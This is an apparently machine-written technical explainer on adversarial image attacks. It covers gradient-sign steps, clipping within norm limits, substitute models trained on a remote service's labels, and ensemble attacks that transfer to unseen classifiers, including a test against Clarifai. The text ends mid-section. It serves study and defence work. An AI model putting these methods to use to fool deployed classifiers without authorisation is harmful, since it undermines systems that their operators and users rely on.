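# Adversarial images made to fool an ensemble of image classifiers

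## Classifiers, gradients and small perturbations

An adversarial image is a picture altered by a small computed amount so that an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, gets it wrong. The alteration, or perturbation, is often too faint for a person to notice. For example, an altered photograph of a cat still looks like a cat to a person, but the classifier labels it a toaster. An attacker normally needs the inner workings of a classifier to compute the perturbation, but a picture made against one classifier sometimes fools another that the attacker has never examined. Researchers first reported this effect, called transfer, in 2013. It tends to be stronger when the attacker optimises one picture against several classifiers at once, which is called an ensemble attack.

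### From pixels to probabilities

To a classifier, a colour image is a list of numbers. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, and in an ordinary image file each of these is a whole number from 0 to 255. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, therefore holds 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. The classifier passes this list through many layers of arithmetic, whose weights were fixed during training, and ends with one raw score for each class. These raw scores are the logits. A last operation, the softmax, turns them into positive numbers that add up to 1. If $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$, its probability is

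$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

and the classifier reports the class with the highest probability, which is also the class with the highest logit.

A classifier with only three classes might give a photograph the logits 5 for "tabby cat", 3 for "lynx" and 0 for "toaster". The exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 1, so the probabilities are about 0.876, 0.119 and 0.006. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change the probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between logits. If the toaster logit rose to 6 and the others stayed the same, the probability of "toaster" would be about 0.7 and the classifier would report that class.

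Adversarial attacks on image classifiers are usually tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. *Adversarial Examples* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017), a survey of the early attacks, judged it the best dataset for evaluating them because smaller collections of digits and thumbnail pictures had proved too easy both to attack and to defend. The version in general use dates from 2012 and belongs to an annual recognition contest. It has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images, divided into 1,000 classes with one label per image (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). Some classes are very similar, such as the 120 dog breeds. The test labels are not public, so researchers normally measure performance on the validation images (*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset*,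 2024).

One of the two families of classifier relevant here is the convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights across the image. Each unit in an early layer therefore responds only to a small neighbourhood, and the same weights can detect a pattern anywhere in the image. In *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012) trained a network with five convolutional layers and 60 million weights. Its top-ranked class was wrong for 39.7 per cent of test images, considerably better than any earlier result.

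*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and treats them like the words of a sentence. A 224 by 224 image gives 196 patches when each is 16 pixels wide. The attention layers connect every patch with every other from the first layer on, whereas each layer of a convolutional network combines only nearby parts of its input.

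### The loss and its gradient

An attacker who wants the cat photograph to come out as "toaster" needs a single number that measures how far the classifier is from that answer. The standard choice is the cross-entropy loss toward the target class $t$, the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives that class:

$$L(x,t) = -\log p_t = -z_t + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

In the three-class example, the loss toward "toaster" is 5.13. It would be 0.35 if the toaster logit were 6, and it approaches zero as the toaster's probability approaches 1. In the second form of the equation, the loss falls when the target's logit rises or the other logits fall. The derivative of the loss with respect to the target's logit is $p_t - 1$, and with respect to any other logit it is that class's probability. For the cat photograph, these derivatives are −0.994 for the toaster, 0.876 for the cat and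 0.119 for the lynx, so at first the loss is much more sensitive to the toaster and cat logits than to the lynx logit. All three derivatives shrink toward zero as the toaster's probability nears 1.

The attacker can change the logits only by changing the pixels. Every layer of the network is differentiable, or nearly so, so the chain rule can carry derivatives back from the logits to the input. This gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, a list of 150,528 numbers, one for each value in the image. An entry of −0.002 means that raising that value by one unit, with all others fixed, lowers the loss by about 0.002. Training uses the same method to adjust the weights while the images stay fixed, whereas the attack adjusts the image and leaves the weights alone. As Carlini and Wagner (2016) explain in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the attacker can use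 the gradient to decide whether to make each pixel brighter or darker.

For a small perturbation $\delta$, the effects of the separate values roughly add up:

$$L(x+\delta,t) \approx L(x,t) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient entry for value $i$. This sum is the reason that tiny changes can do so much. Suppose, for illustration, that the entries average only four millionths in size, ignoring sign. Moving each of the 150,528 values by 8 units, each in its helpful direction, gives a predicted fall of 150,528 × 8 × 0.000004, or about 4.8. That is nearly the whole of the cat photograph's 5.13, although no single value has contributed more than a sliver. The approximation gets worse as the image moves away from its starting point, and most attacks therefore take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

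### How large a small change is

An attacker with no limit could simply replace the cat with a picture of a toaster. The problem is only interesting under a constraint on the perturbation, and the constraint needs a measure of size. The usual measures belong to one family, the p-norms:

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

When $p = 2$, this is the Euclidean norm, or straight-line distance in a space with 150,528 dimensions. As $p$ goes to infinity, the largest entry dominates and the norm approaches the maximum norm, $\max_i |\delta_i|$. Carlini and Wagner describe the maximum norm as a budget in which any number of pixels may change, each by up to the limit.

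Once the attacker has chosen a norm and a perturbation limit $\epsilon$, the permitted images form a norm ball around the clean image $x$. In the notation of Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, a benchmark of more than a hundred transfer attacks,

$$\mathcal{B}_\epsilon(x) = \{x' : \|x - x'\|_p \le \epsilon\}$$

This set is a ball under the Euclidean norm and a cube under the maximum norm. The cube is easy to stay inside because the attacker can correct each value separately, moving any that a step carries too far back to the nearest permitted value. Values must also stay between 0 and 255. Some papers use a scale from 0 to 1 instead, where a limit of 8 becomes 8/255, or about 0.031.

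The two norms can give very different impressions of the same perturbation. Take a limit of 8 per value on a 224 by 224 colour image. If only one value changes, by the full 8, the Euclidean norm is also 8. If all of them do, it is

$$\sqrt{150{,}528 \times 8^2} = 8 \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 8 \times 388 \approx 3{,}104$$

So a maximum-norm limit of 8 allows perturbations with Euclidean norms from almost nothing up to about 3,104. Conversely, a Euclidean limit of 3,104 allows both a hard-to-see change of 8 units across the whole picture and an obvious one that turns a 7 by 7 square of pixels from black to white. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such distance perfectly measures what people perceive, and they use the p-norms mainly because other researchers do.

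Some papers report a third quantity, the root-mean-square change, which is the Euclidean norm divided by the square root of the number of values $n$:

$$\mathrm{RMS}(\delta) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \delta_i^2} = \frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

The root-mean-square change, $\mathrm{RMS}(\delta)$, can never exceed the maximum change. If $m$ is the largest $|\delta_i|$, then every $\delta_i^2$ is at most $m^2$, so their average is too, and taking the square root gives $\mathrm{RMS}(\delta) \le m$. The two are equal only if every value changes by exactly $m$, up or down. A perturbation whose values are spread evenly between −8 and 8 has a maximum of 8 but a root-mean-square of about 4.6.

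A limit on the root-mean-square change does not impose the same limit on the maximum change. The black-to-white square, for example, has a root-mean-square change just under 8 and a maximum of 255. A maximum-norm limit of 8 is therefore much stricter than a root-mean-square limit of 8, and anyone comparing two papers has to check which measure each one used. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) gives its distortions as root-mean-square values, while Wang and colleagues use the maximum norm. Carlini and Wagner describe the plain Euclidean distance as "root-mean-square", although the two differ by a factor of 388 on a 224 by 224 image.

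How much an attack needs to change an image depends heavily on what the attacker knows. In an extreme case, Carlini and Wagner made Inception-v3, a convolutional network whose weights they had, misclassify ImageNet pictures by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel, a change of 1 on the 0 to 255 scale. Benchmarks of transfer attacks allow larger changes, commonly up to 16, which is the limit Wang and colleagues use.

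### Goals, access and success

In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the classifier output a particular wrong class chosen in advance, while in an untargeted attack any wrong class will do. The targeted attacker searches the norm ball for the image $x'$ that minimises the loss $L(x',t)$, where $t$ is the chosen class, and the untargeted attacker searches it for the image that maximises $L(x',y)$, where $y$ is the correct class. Yuan and colleagues point out that the untargeted task is easier because there are more directions in which to push the answer. Carlini and Wagner regard it as a shortcut for running a targeted attack toward every wrong class and keeping the successful one with the smallest change.

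NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes white-box attacks, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, in which the attacker knows little or nothing about it and can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. In gray-box attacks, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the weights. Computing a system's pixel gradients requires its weights. Without them, an attacker can estimate the gradients by sending the system many slightly different images, or can compute gradients on another model and hope that the finished image also fools the target. The model that supplies the gradients is called the surrogate, and the one on which the attacker tests the finished image is called the victim. In a pure transfer attack, the attacker doesn't use the victim until the image is complete.

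An attack's success rate can drop steeply between surrogate and victim. Wang and colleagues ran a plain untargeted attack, with ten small gradient steps, on the convolutional network ResNet-50. The resulting images fooled ResNet-50 itself 99.6 per cent of the time. They fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 36.5 per cent of the time and a vision transformer 7.5 per cent of the time. Even these victims resembled the surrogate, because all of them were ImageNet classifiers with the same list of classes. By NIST's definitions, an attacker who has data like the victim's training data is running a gray-box attack, so "black-box" results from such benchmarks are weaker evidence about an unknown commercial system than the label suggests.

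Percentages like these are success rates, and there are two kinds. For $N$ adversarial images $x'_i$ with correct classes $y_i$ and target classes $t_i$, and a victim that reports the class $f(x'_i)$,

$$\text{untargeted rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[f(x'_i) \ne y_i], \qquad \text{targeted rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbb{1}[f(x'_i) = t_i]$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* reports the targeted kind under the name "matching rate".

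The two rates have very different baselines. A classifier makes mistakes even on clean photographs, and the untargeted formula counts each mistake as a success for the attacker. Against the network that Krizhevsky and colleagues trained, an attacker who changed nothing would have had an untargeted rate of 39.7 per cent. Researchers can reduce the problem by starting only from images that the victim classifies correctly, but a low untargeted rate always needs checking against the victim's ordinary error rate.

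Accidental success is far rarer in a targeted attack over 1,000 classes. A classifier that guessed at random would hit the target 0.1 per cent of the time. A real classifier shown an unaltered image usually gives the correct answer, so even with an error rate of 39.7 per cent, it would hit a target drawn at random from the 999 wrong classes only about 0.04 per cent of the time. Accidental success is more likely if the target resembles the true class. A classifier may well confuse two similar breeds of dog without any attack, so it matters how an experimenter picks the targets. Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target.

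A method that works well for untargeted attacks can be much less successful at targeted ones. DeCoWA, an attack in the benchmark of Wang and colleagues, warps the image slightly whenever it computes a gradient. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, its untargeted images fooled VGG-16 98.7 per cent of the time and the vision transformer 59.8 per cent of the time. Its targeted images, made with 300 steps instead of ten, were assigned to the chosen class 20.7 per cent of the time by VGG-16 and 7.2 per cent of the time by the vision transformer. The 7.2 per cent rate is still about seventy times what random guessing would give.

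## 2013 to 2017: from fooling one network to fooling several

### Transfer between digit classifiers

The first experiments on transfer used handwritten digits and very small networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, were investigating how stable a network's answer is in the immediate neighbourhood of an image. For an image $x$ and a wrong label $t$, they searched for the smallest perturbation that would produce that label:

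$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta)=t, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]^n$$

The last condition keeps the pixel values in range, on a scale from 0 to 1. The condition on the label is awkward, because a label jumps from one class to the next and gives an optimiser no slope to follow. They therefore put the loss toward $t$ in its place and minimised

$$c\,\|\delta\| + L(x+\delta,t)$$

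with L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that estimates the curvature of a function from successive gradients. The constant $c$ sets the penalty on large perturbations, and they searched over its values for a small perturbation that still produced the label. The method worked on every image they tried. Against AlexNet, the ImageNet network of Krizhevsky and colleagues, it made randomly chosen photographs come out as "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065, or 1.7 on the 0 to 255 scale.

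They tested transfer only on MNIST, a collection of 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of digits, each 28 by 28 grey pixels. Images made for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units fooled a network with two hidden layers of 100 units 20.3 per cent of the time. Images made for the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6 per cent of the time. Both networks classified the clean versions of these images perfectly, so the errors came from the perturbations. Some of the other figures overstate transfer. For example, one simple linear classifier got 21.1 per cent of the images made for the 100-unit network wrong, but it already got 21.2 per cent of the clean images wrong.

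In a second experiment, Szegedy and colleagues split the training digits into two halves and trained separate networks on each. Images made to fool one network fooled a network of the same design, trained on the other half, 5.9 per cent of the time, compared with an ordinary error rate of 2.1 per cent. When they enlarged the perturbations to a root-mean-square change of 0.1, about 25 on the 0 to 255 scale, the rate rose to 43 per cent. Random noise of that size caused errors only 2.7 per cent of the time. The smallest perturbation that fools one network moves the image just across that network's decision boundary, which is probably why so few of the original images fooled the other network and why enlarging the perturbations helped so much.

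The paper was runner-up for the first test-of-time award given by ICLR, a machine-learning conference (NYU Courant, *Runner up for test-of-time award at ICLR '24*). ICLR credits it with helping to start research on adversarial attacks and defences.

### One step along the sign of the gradient

The L-BFGS search had to solve an optimisation problem for every image. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step that needs one gradient:

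$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the correct class, and the sign function keeps only the direction of each gradient entry, up or down. Almost every value in the image therefore moves by exactly $\epsilon$, which takes the image to a corner of the cube that a maximum-norm limit allows. If the loss were a linear function of the pixels, no other point in the cube would raise it more, because every value moves as far as it may in its helpful direction, for a total rise of $\epsilon\sum_i |g_i|$. An attacker with a target class $t$ uses the gradient of the loss toward $t$ and steps the other way, so that the loss falls:

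$$x' = x - \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,t)\big)$$

Untargeted images of this kind, made with $\epsilon = 0.25$ on the 0 to 1 scale, gave a multilayer network an error rate of 89.4 per cent on MNIST. That limit is about 64 on the 0 to 255 scale, far more than any ImageNet benchmark would allow, but people can still read the digits because nearly all the pixels are pure black or pure white. Goodfellow and colleagues showed an ImageNet photograph that GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, misclassified after a change about the size of the lowest-order bit. They took the success of such a crude step as evidence that networks behave almost linearly, and later work tested this explanation on larger models. Other researchers soon repeated the sign step many times with a smaller $\epsilon$.

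The same paper contains an early attack on several networks at once, which tested whether averaging the outputs of many networks would protect against adversarial images. Goodfellow and colleagues trained twelve networks on MNIST from different random starting points and found that averaging offered little protection. The combined classifier got 91.1 per cent of images wrong when they computed the perturbation against all twelve networks, and 87.9 per cent when they computed it against only one. The twelve networks were both the surrogates and the victim, so the experiment did not measure whether images made to fool all twelve would also fool a thirteenth.

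### Copying a remote classifier

Both methods need the network's weights, but online classification services normally return only a label. Biggio and colleagues had suggested a way round this in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017), first published in 2013. The attacker trains a surrogate classifier on data similar to the target's training data, preferably with labels assigned by the target, and attacks the surrogate. Doing this for images would ordinarily require a large training set.

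Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, showed that a few dozen images per class, or fewer, could be enough. The attacker sends them to the victim for labels and trains a first substitute network on the answers. Each image $x$ then yields a new one,

$$x_{\text{new}} = x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x F_{k}(x)\big)$$

where $k$ is the label that the victim gave $x$, $F_k$ is the substitute's output for that label, and $\lambda$ is a small step size. The new images lie in directions in which the substitute's answer changes quickly, so the victim's labels for them help to locate its boundaries. The attacker adds them to the training set, which doubles in size, and repeats the process. Images of random noise did not work as training data. At the end, the attacker makes adversarial images by applying the sign step to the substitute.

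Papernot and colleagues tried this on MetaMind, a service that trained classifiers for its customers. Starting from 100 digits they had drawn with a laptop trackpad, they used 6,400 labels to train a substitute. The substitute classified only 67 per cent of the MNIST test digits correctly, but images made with it fooled MetaMind's classifier 78.7 per cent of the time, or 84.2 per cent when they started from 150 MNIST test digits. Images from simpler substitutes, trained with only 800 queries, fooled a classifier hosted by Amazon 96.2 per cent of the time and one hosted by Google 88.9 per cent. On unaltered images, these services were wrong between 5 and 8 per cent of the time.

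The services were real, but Papernot and colleagues had each one train a classifier on MNIST training digits they uploaded, rather than attacking a product already in use. The perturbation limit was 0.3, or about 77 on the 0 to 255 scale, and the attacks were untargeted. As the perturbation grew, MetaMind's classifier classified most digits as 4s or 8s, so the attacker could cause errors but had little control over which wrong answer came back. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), by Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, extended the method to other kinds of classifier and found that neural networks and logistic regression could each serve as substitutes for every kind studied except decision trees.

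### Five ImageNet networks and a hundred photographs

None of this work tested whether a target label chosen by the attacker would carry over to another model, and nearly all the transfer results came from images of digits. Yanpei Liu, Xinyun Chen, Chang Liu and Dawn Song addressed both gaps in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*. They used five convolutional networks with public weights: VGG-16, GoogLeNet and three ResNets with 50, 101 and 152 layers. The networks' accuracy on the ImageNet validation set ranged from 68.3 to 74.6 per cent.

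They drew 100 photographs at random from those in that set that all five networks classified correctly, so every untargeted success came from the perturbation and not from an ordinary error. They also chose a target label for each photograph by hand, far in meaning from the true label, so that a victim network was unlikely to output the target just by confusing similar classes. This careful selection kept the sample small. With 100 images, a measured rate of 40 per cent has a margin of error of about plus or minus ten percentage points.

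The untargeted attack on a single surrogate minimised $-\log(1-p_y)$, which falls as the probability of the correct class falls, using Adam, an optimiser common in training neural networks. For each pixel value, Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and divides the first by the square root of the second. The step length therefore depends mainly on a setting called the learning rate and much less on the size of the gradient. After 100 iterations at a learning rate of 4, the images had changed by a root-mean-square of about 23 on the 0 to 255 scale.

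These images always fooled the surrogate they were made for. The other networks classified 5 to 39 per cent of them correctly, an untargeted success rate of 61 to 95 per cent. GoogLeNet had the lowest accuracy, on images made for VGG-16, and ResNet-152 had the highest, on images made for GoogLeNet. ResNet-152 correctly classified 23 per cent of the images made for ResNet-50 and 22 per cent of those made for VGG-16, so sharing a design with the surrogate did not make it easier to fool.

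Whether the images fooled other networks depended partly on the size of the perturbation. When Liu and colleagues lowered the learning rate until the root-mean-square change was between 1.2 and 1.6, the images still always fooled the surrogate network they were made on, but the other networks classified 84 to 100 per cent of them correctly. Size alone wasn't enough, since every network stayed at least 66 per cent accurate on images with random noise at a root-mean-square change of about 23.6.

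When two networks both misclassified an image made by an untargeted attack on VGG-16, they gave the same wrong label between 13 and 40 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. That is far above chance with 999 wrong labels available. Part of the agreement is probably due to a few labels that networks tend to give perturbed images in general, much like 4 and 8 at MetaMind. "Jigsaw puzzle" alone accounted for 7 to 15 per cent of each network's wrong answers.

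Targeted attacks rarely transferred to other networks. With the cross-entropy loss toward the target and about the same amount of change, the attack produced the target label on its own surrogate for all 100 images, but on the other networks for at most 4 per cent. Raising the root-mean-square change to about 31 increased the highest rate to only 5 per cent. Even when Liu and colleagues counted any image as a success if the target was among the victim's five highest-scoring labels, the rate was no higher than 11 per cent for any pair of networks.

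### Why a single step rarely reaches a chosen label

Liu and colleagues also tried one large step in place of 100 small ones, which worked well for untargeted attacks. A step along the plain gradient, without the sign function, left the other networks 7 to 25 per cent accurate at a root-mean-square change of about 23.5, comparable with the full optimisation. A step using the sign function was somewhat less effective, leaving them 8 to 46 per cent accurate.

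A single plain-gradient step toward a chosen label produced that label for only 1 per cent of images, even on the network that had supplied the gradient, so poor transfer between networks doesn't explain the failure. Carlini and Wagner got a similar result on Inception-v3, although they let the attack choose the best step length for each image. One step along the sign of the gradient reached a randomly chosen target 2 per cent of the time, while many small steps reached it 99 per cent of the time. On two datasets with only ten classes each, one step succeeded 42 and 51 per cent of the time.

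This is largely because a single-step attack can only produce images that lie on one line through the clean image. Once the attacker has computed the gradient, the only remaining choice is how far to go. If the classifier does not assign the target label anywhere on that line, no step length will work. Liu and colleagues counted the labels that five classifiers assigned across a plane of images around a photograph of an anemone fish. One axis was VGG-16's gradient and the other was a random direction at right angles to it. ResNet-50 gave 9 different labels, VGG-16 and ResNet-152 gave 10 each, and ResNet-101 and GoogLeNet gave 21 each. Each classifier therefore left at least 979 of the 1,000 possible labels unused.

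The count comes from one photograph and uses the gradient of the untargeted attack. A gradient toward a chosen label points in a different direction, and that label should be somewhat easier to find there, so the count illustrates the difficulty but doesn't measure it.

The loss may be another reason, since its gradient weights each class other than the target by that class's probability. For a clean photograph, almost all the probability belongs to the correct class, so the first gradient mostly reflects how to lower that class and raise the target, and hardly reflects the other 998. A long step can raise one of those others by accident. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of this in an appendix, saying they expected one-step attacks toward a chosen class to work less well as the number of classes grew. With many small steps, a third class that starts to rise gains weight in the next gradient,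 so the next step pushes it back down.

### Optimising against four networks at once

Repeated steps solved the problem on the surrogate but left targeted transfer at 5 per cent or less. Liu and colleagues guessed that an image which fools several networks is more likely to fool another one too. They therefore looked for an image to which a group of surrogates would, on average, give a high probability of the target. For $k$ surrogates, where $p_t^{(i)}(x')$ is the probability that surrogate $i$ gives the target class, the objective is

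$$\min_{x'} \; -\log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k}\alpha_i\,p_t^{(i)}(x')\Big) + \lambda\,d(x,x')$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1, and Liu and colleagues made them equal. The distance $d$ is the root-mean-square change, and $\lambda$ determines how strongly the objective penalises it.

The objective averages the networks' probabilities before taking the logarithm, so an image can reach a low loss without fooling every surrogate. Suppose three of four networks give the target a probability of 1 and the fourth gives it 0. The mean is 0.75 and the loss is 0.29, so fooling the fourth network too could lower the loss by at most 0.29. If only one network gave the target a probability of 1 and the others gave it 0, the loss would be 1.39. Later attacks average the networks' values at other points in the calculation.

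The optimisation ran for 100 iterations. In each one, Liu and colleagues computed a separate Adam update for each of the four networks, added the four updates together and applied the sum to the image:

$$x' \leftarrow x' + u_1 + u_2 + u_3 + u_4$$

This differs a little from following the gradient of the objective. In that gradient, a network that gives the target a tiny probability contributes very little, because the slope of a probability near zero is also tiny. Adam rescales each network's contribution before the addition, so such a network can still change the image substantially.

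Liu and colleagues made images with four of the five networks and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each network in turn. The table gives the results as percentages of the 100 images, next to the best result from any single surrogate against the same victim.

| Excluded network (victim) | Target label reached, best single surrogate | Target label reached, four surrogates | Accuracy after untargeted attack, best single surrogate | Accuracy after untargeted attack, four surrogates |
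|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 5 | 38 | 19 | 0 |
| ResNet-101 | 2 | 43 | 13 | 1 |
| ResNet-50 | 2 | 46 | 17 | 2 |
| VGG-16 | 2 | 24 | 19 | 6 |
| GoogLeNet | 1 | 11 | 5 | 5 |

In the targeted comparison, the single-surrogate and ensemble images both had a root-mean-square change of about 30 or 31, so a larger perturbation does not explain the ensemble's advantage. In the untargeted comparison, the ensemble images were less distorted, with a change of about 17 compared with 23. GoogLeNet was the only victim on which the ensemble did no better than the best single surrogate, VGG-16, although the ensemble needed a smaller change.

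Attacking an ensemble also required updating the image repeatedly. When Liu and colleagues took a single large step against four networks at once, with a root-mean-square change of 30 to 31, even those four networks classified at most 1 per cent of the images as the target class. They suspected that the networks' gradients pointed in nearly unrelated directions.

Targeted success was much higher on the three ResNets than on VGG-16 or GoogLeNet, possibly because the ensemble used against each ResNet included the other two, whereas VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no surrogate from their own family. However, sharing a family made little difference in the untargeted attacks with a single surrogate, and five networks are too few to settle the question. The differences among the three ResNets are within the margin of error. Many images that missed still brought the target into the victim's five highest-scoring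 labels. Counting these as successes raises the rates to between 86 and 88 per cent for the ResNets, 51 per cent for VGG-16 and 32 per cent for GoogLeNet.

The images also did not always fool the surrogate networks used to make them. Each surrogate assigned them to the target between 63 and 99 per cent of the time, depending on the network and the group. Liu and colleagues attributed this to the objective, which does not directly require the images to fool each network.

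These perturbations were large by later standards. Liu and colleagues removed the distance term from the objective in all their optimisation experiments by setting $\lambda$ to zero. They had noticed that Adam, when it starts from the clean image, finds a nearby adversarial image even without this term, and they controlled the amount of change through the learning rate. For the targeted ensemble attack, the learning rate was 8 for each network. Adam's first update moves nearly every value by about the learning rate, so if the updates for four networks all push a pixel in the same direction, the first iteration alone can move it by about 32 units.

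The root-mean-square change never exceeds the maximum change, so images with a root-mean-square change of about 30 must exceed the benchmarks' usual maximum-norm limit of 16. The untargeted ensemble images, at 17 to 18, also slightly exceeded it. The targeted rates of 11 to 46 per cent are therefore not directly comparable with figures from those benchmarks.

### The test on Clarifai

The five networks had all learned the same 1,000 classes from the same training images. For a harder test, Liu and colleagues used the image classification service that Clarifai sold over the internet. They did not know its models or training data, and its labels differed from ImageNet's. Unlike Papernot and colleagues, they did not supply the training data or use the service's answers to build a substitute.

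They first submitted the 100 clean photographs and judged the returned labels correct. They then submitted 400 adversarial images: one targeted and one untargeted set made with VGG-16 alone, and one of each made with an ensemble of the four networks other than ResNet-152. Most of the images in both untargeted sets fooled Clarifai. Among the targeted images, Clarifai returned labels unrelated to the true content for 57 per cent of those made with VGG-16 and 76 per cent of those made with the ensemble. It returned labels close to the target for 2 per cent and 18 per cent respectively.

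"Close to the target" was a matter of judgement, because Clarifai often had no label that exactly matched the target. For a photograph of rose hips with the target "stupa", a Buddhist monument, Clarifai returned "Buddha", "gold" and "temple". For a pug with the target "sea lion", it returned "sea seal" and "ocean". Other images missed the target. For example, a water buffalo with the target "rugby ball" produced "pastime", "print" and "illustration". Liu and colleagues describe their scoring only as "based on a subjective measure". In their published examples, they listed each image's rarest labels first and used Clarifai's confidence only to break ties, so the lists do not show which label Clarifai ranked highest.

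Another weakness of the comparison is that the ensemble images were more heavily distorted, with a root-mean-square change of 30.7 against 23.6 for the VGG-16 images. The extra distortion could explain some of the difference between 57 and 76 per cent, since random noise with a root-mean-square change of 28 lowered the accuracy of the five ImageNet networks to between 55 and 79 per cent. It is less likely to explain the rise from 2 to 18 per cent, because on the ImageNet networks random noise never produced the target label, and using the larger perturbation with a single surrogate barely helped.

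## 2017 to 2018: how the models' outputs are averaged and the image is updated

The researchers who built ensemble attacks in 2017 and 2018 changed each pixel value by a small fixed step and kept the image within a norm ball, a fixed maximum distance from the original. Liu and colleagues had set no fixed limit on the perturbation. The later researchers also averaged the surrogate models' outputs at different points in the calculation, which affects how much each surrogate influences the image.

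### One iteration of the attack

The attack starts from the clean image, $x_0 = x$, with a target class $t$ and $k$ surrogates. Each iteration has five steps:

1. The attacker runs the current image $x_n$ through every surrogate and collects $k$ sets of logits.
2. The attacker combines these outputs into a single probability $P$ for the target class and computes the loss $J = -\log P$.
3. The chain rule carries the derivatives of $J$ back through all the surrogates to the pixels, which gives one gradient, $g_n = \nabla_x J(x_n)$.
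4. Every pixel value moves by a fixed step $\eta$, up or down, against the sign of its gradient entry.
5. The attacker clips the result, moving any value outside the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value.

The last two steps together are

$$x_{n+1} = \mathrm{clip}\big(x_n - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(g_n)\big)$$

and the attacker then returns to the first step with the new image. Ten iterations against four surrogates take forty forward passes and forty backward passes.

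The repeated sign step comes from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), by Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, who used it against one network at a time. They set the step to 1 on the 0 to 255 scale and chose the number of iterations by a rule of thumb, the smaller of $\epsilon + 4$ and $1.25\epsilon$. This gives 10 iterations for a limit of 8 and 20 for a limit of 16, a few more than a pixel value needs to reach the edge of the norm ball.

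### Why the step uses only the sign

As with the single large step, moving every value by the full $\eta$ in whichever direction lowers the loss gives the largest predicted fall that a maximum-norm limit allows, $\eta\sum_i |g_i|$. A step along the plain gradient gives a smaller predicted fall under the same limit.

For an image with only two values, gradient entries of 0.003 and −0.001, and a step of 2, the sign step changes the values by −2 and +2, for a predicted fall in the loss of 0.008. A step along the plain gradient has to keep the 3 to 1 ratio between the entries, so the largest one within the limit of 2 per value changes them by −2 and +0.67, for a predicted fall of 0.0067. The plain gradient is the steepest direction under a Euclidean limit, where a large change to one value leaves less room for changes to the others. Lecture notes from MIT CSAIL derive the sign rule for a linear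 model, for which the prediction is exact.

The sign step does not depend on the overall size of the gradient. If the loss were a thousand times smaller everywhere, every pixel value would still move by the same amount. When several surrogates contribute to the gradient, only the relative sizes of their contributions affect the step.

### Clipping

The perturbation limit and the valid pixel range together give each value its own lower and upper bound:

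$$\max(x_i - \epsilon,\, 0) \;\le\; x'_i \;\le\; \min(x_i + \epsilon,\, 255)$$

With a limit of 32 and a step of 2, a value that starts at 100 and always moves up reaches 132 after 16 steps. Further upward steps have no effect because clipping returns the value to 132. If the sign of its gradient reverses, the value drops to 130 on the next step. A value that starts at 240 can rise only to 255, which it reaches after eight steps.

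These settings come from *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), in which Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues made images to test on people. They compressed the pixel values of the clean photographs into the range from 40 to 215, so that bright and dark areas could change by 32 in either direction without losing part of the perturbation. If the largest change in a finished perturbation was below the limit, they scaled the perturbation up to the limit to make all the images comparable.

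In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) set the step size to the perturbation limit divided by the number of iterations. With a limit of 16 and ten iterations, the step is 1.6, so the image cannot leave the norm ball, and a pixel value reaches the limit only if all ten steps change it in the same direction.

Researchers often call the combination of steps and clipping "projected gradient descent". In *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), a report on a 2017 contest, Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues find the name confusing because it already referred to a much more general optimisation method. In work on adversarial images, the name usually means a version that starts from a random point in the norm ball instead of the clean image.

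### Probabilities, losses or logits

If surrogate $i$ gives the target a probability $p_i$, the loss that Liu and colleagues used, with equal weights, is

$$J_{\text{prob}} = -\log\Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} p_i\Big)$$

Dong and colleagues compared this with two alternatives. One takes the logarithm first and averages the surrogates' losses:

$$J_{\text{loss}} = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log p_i$$

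The other averages the logits. For every class $c$, the attacker averages the $k$ logits $z_{i,c}$, applies the softmax once to the averages, and takes the usual loss toward the target:

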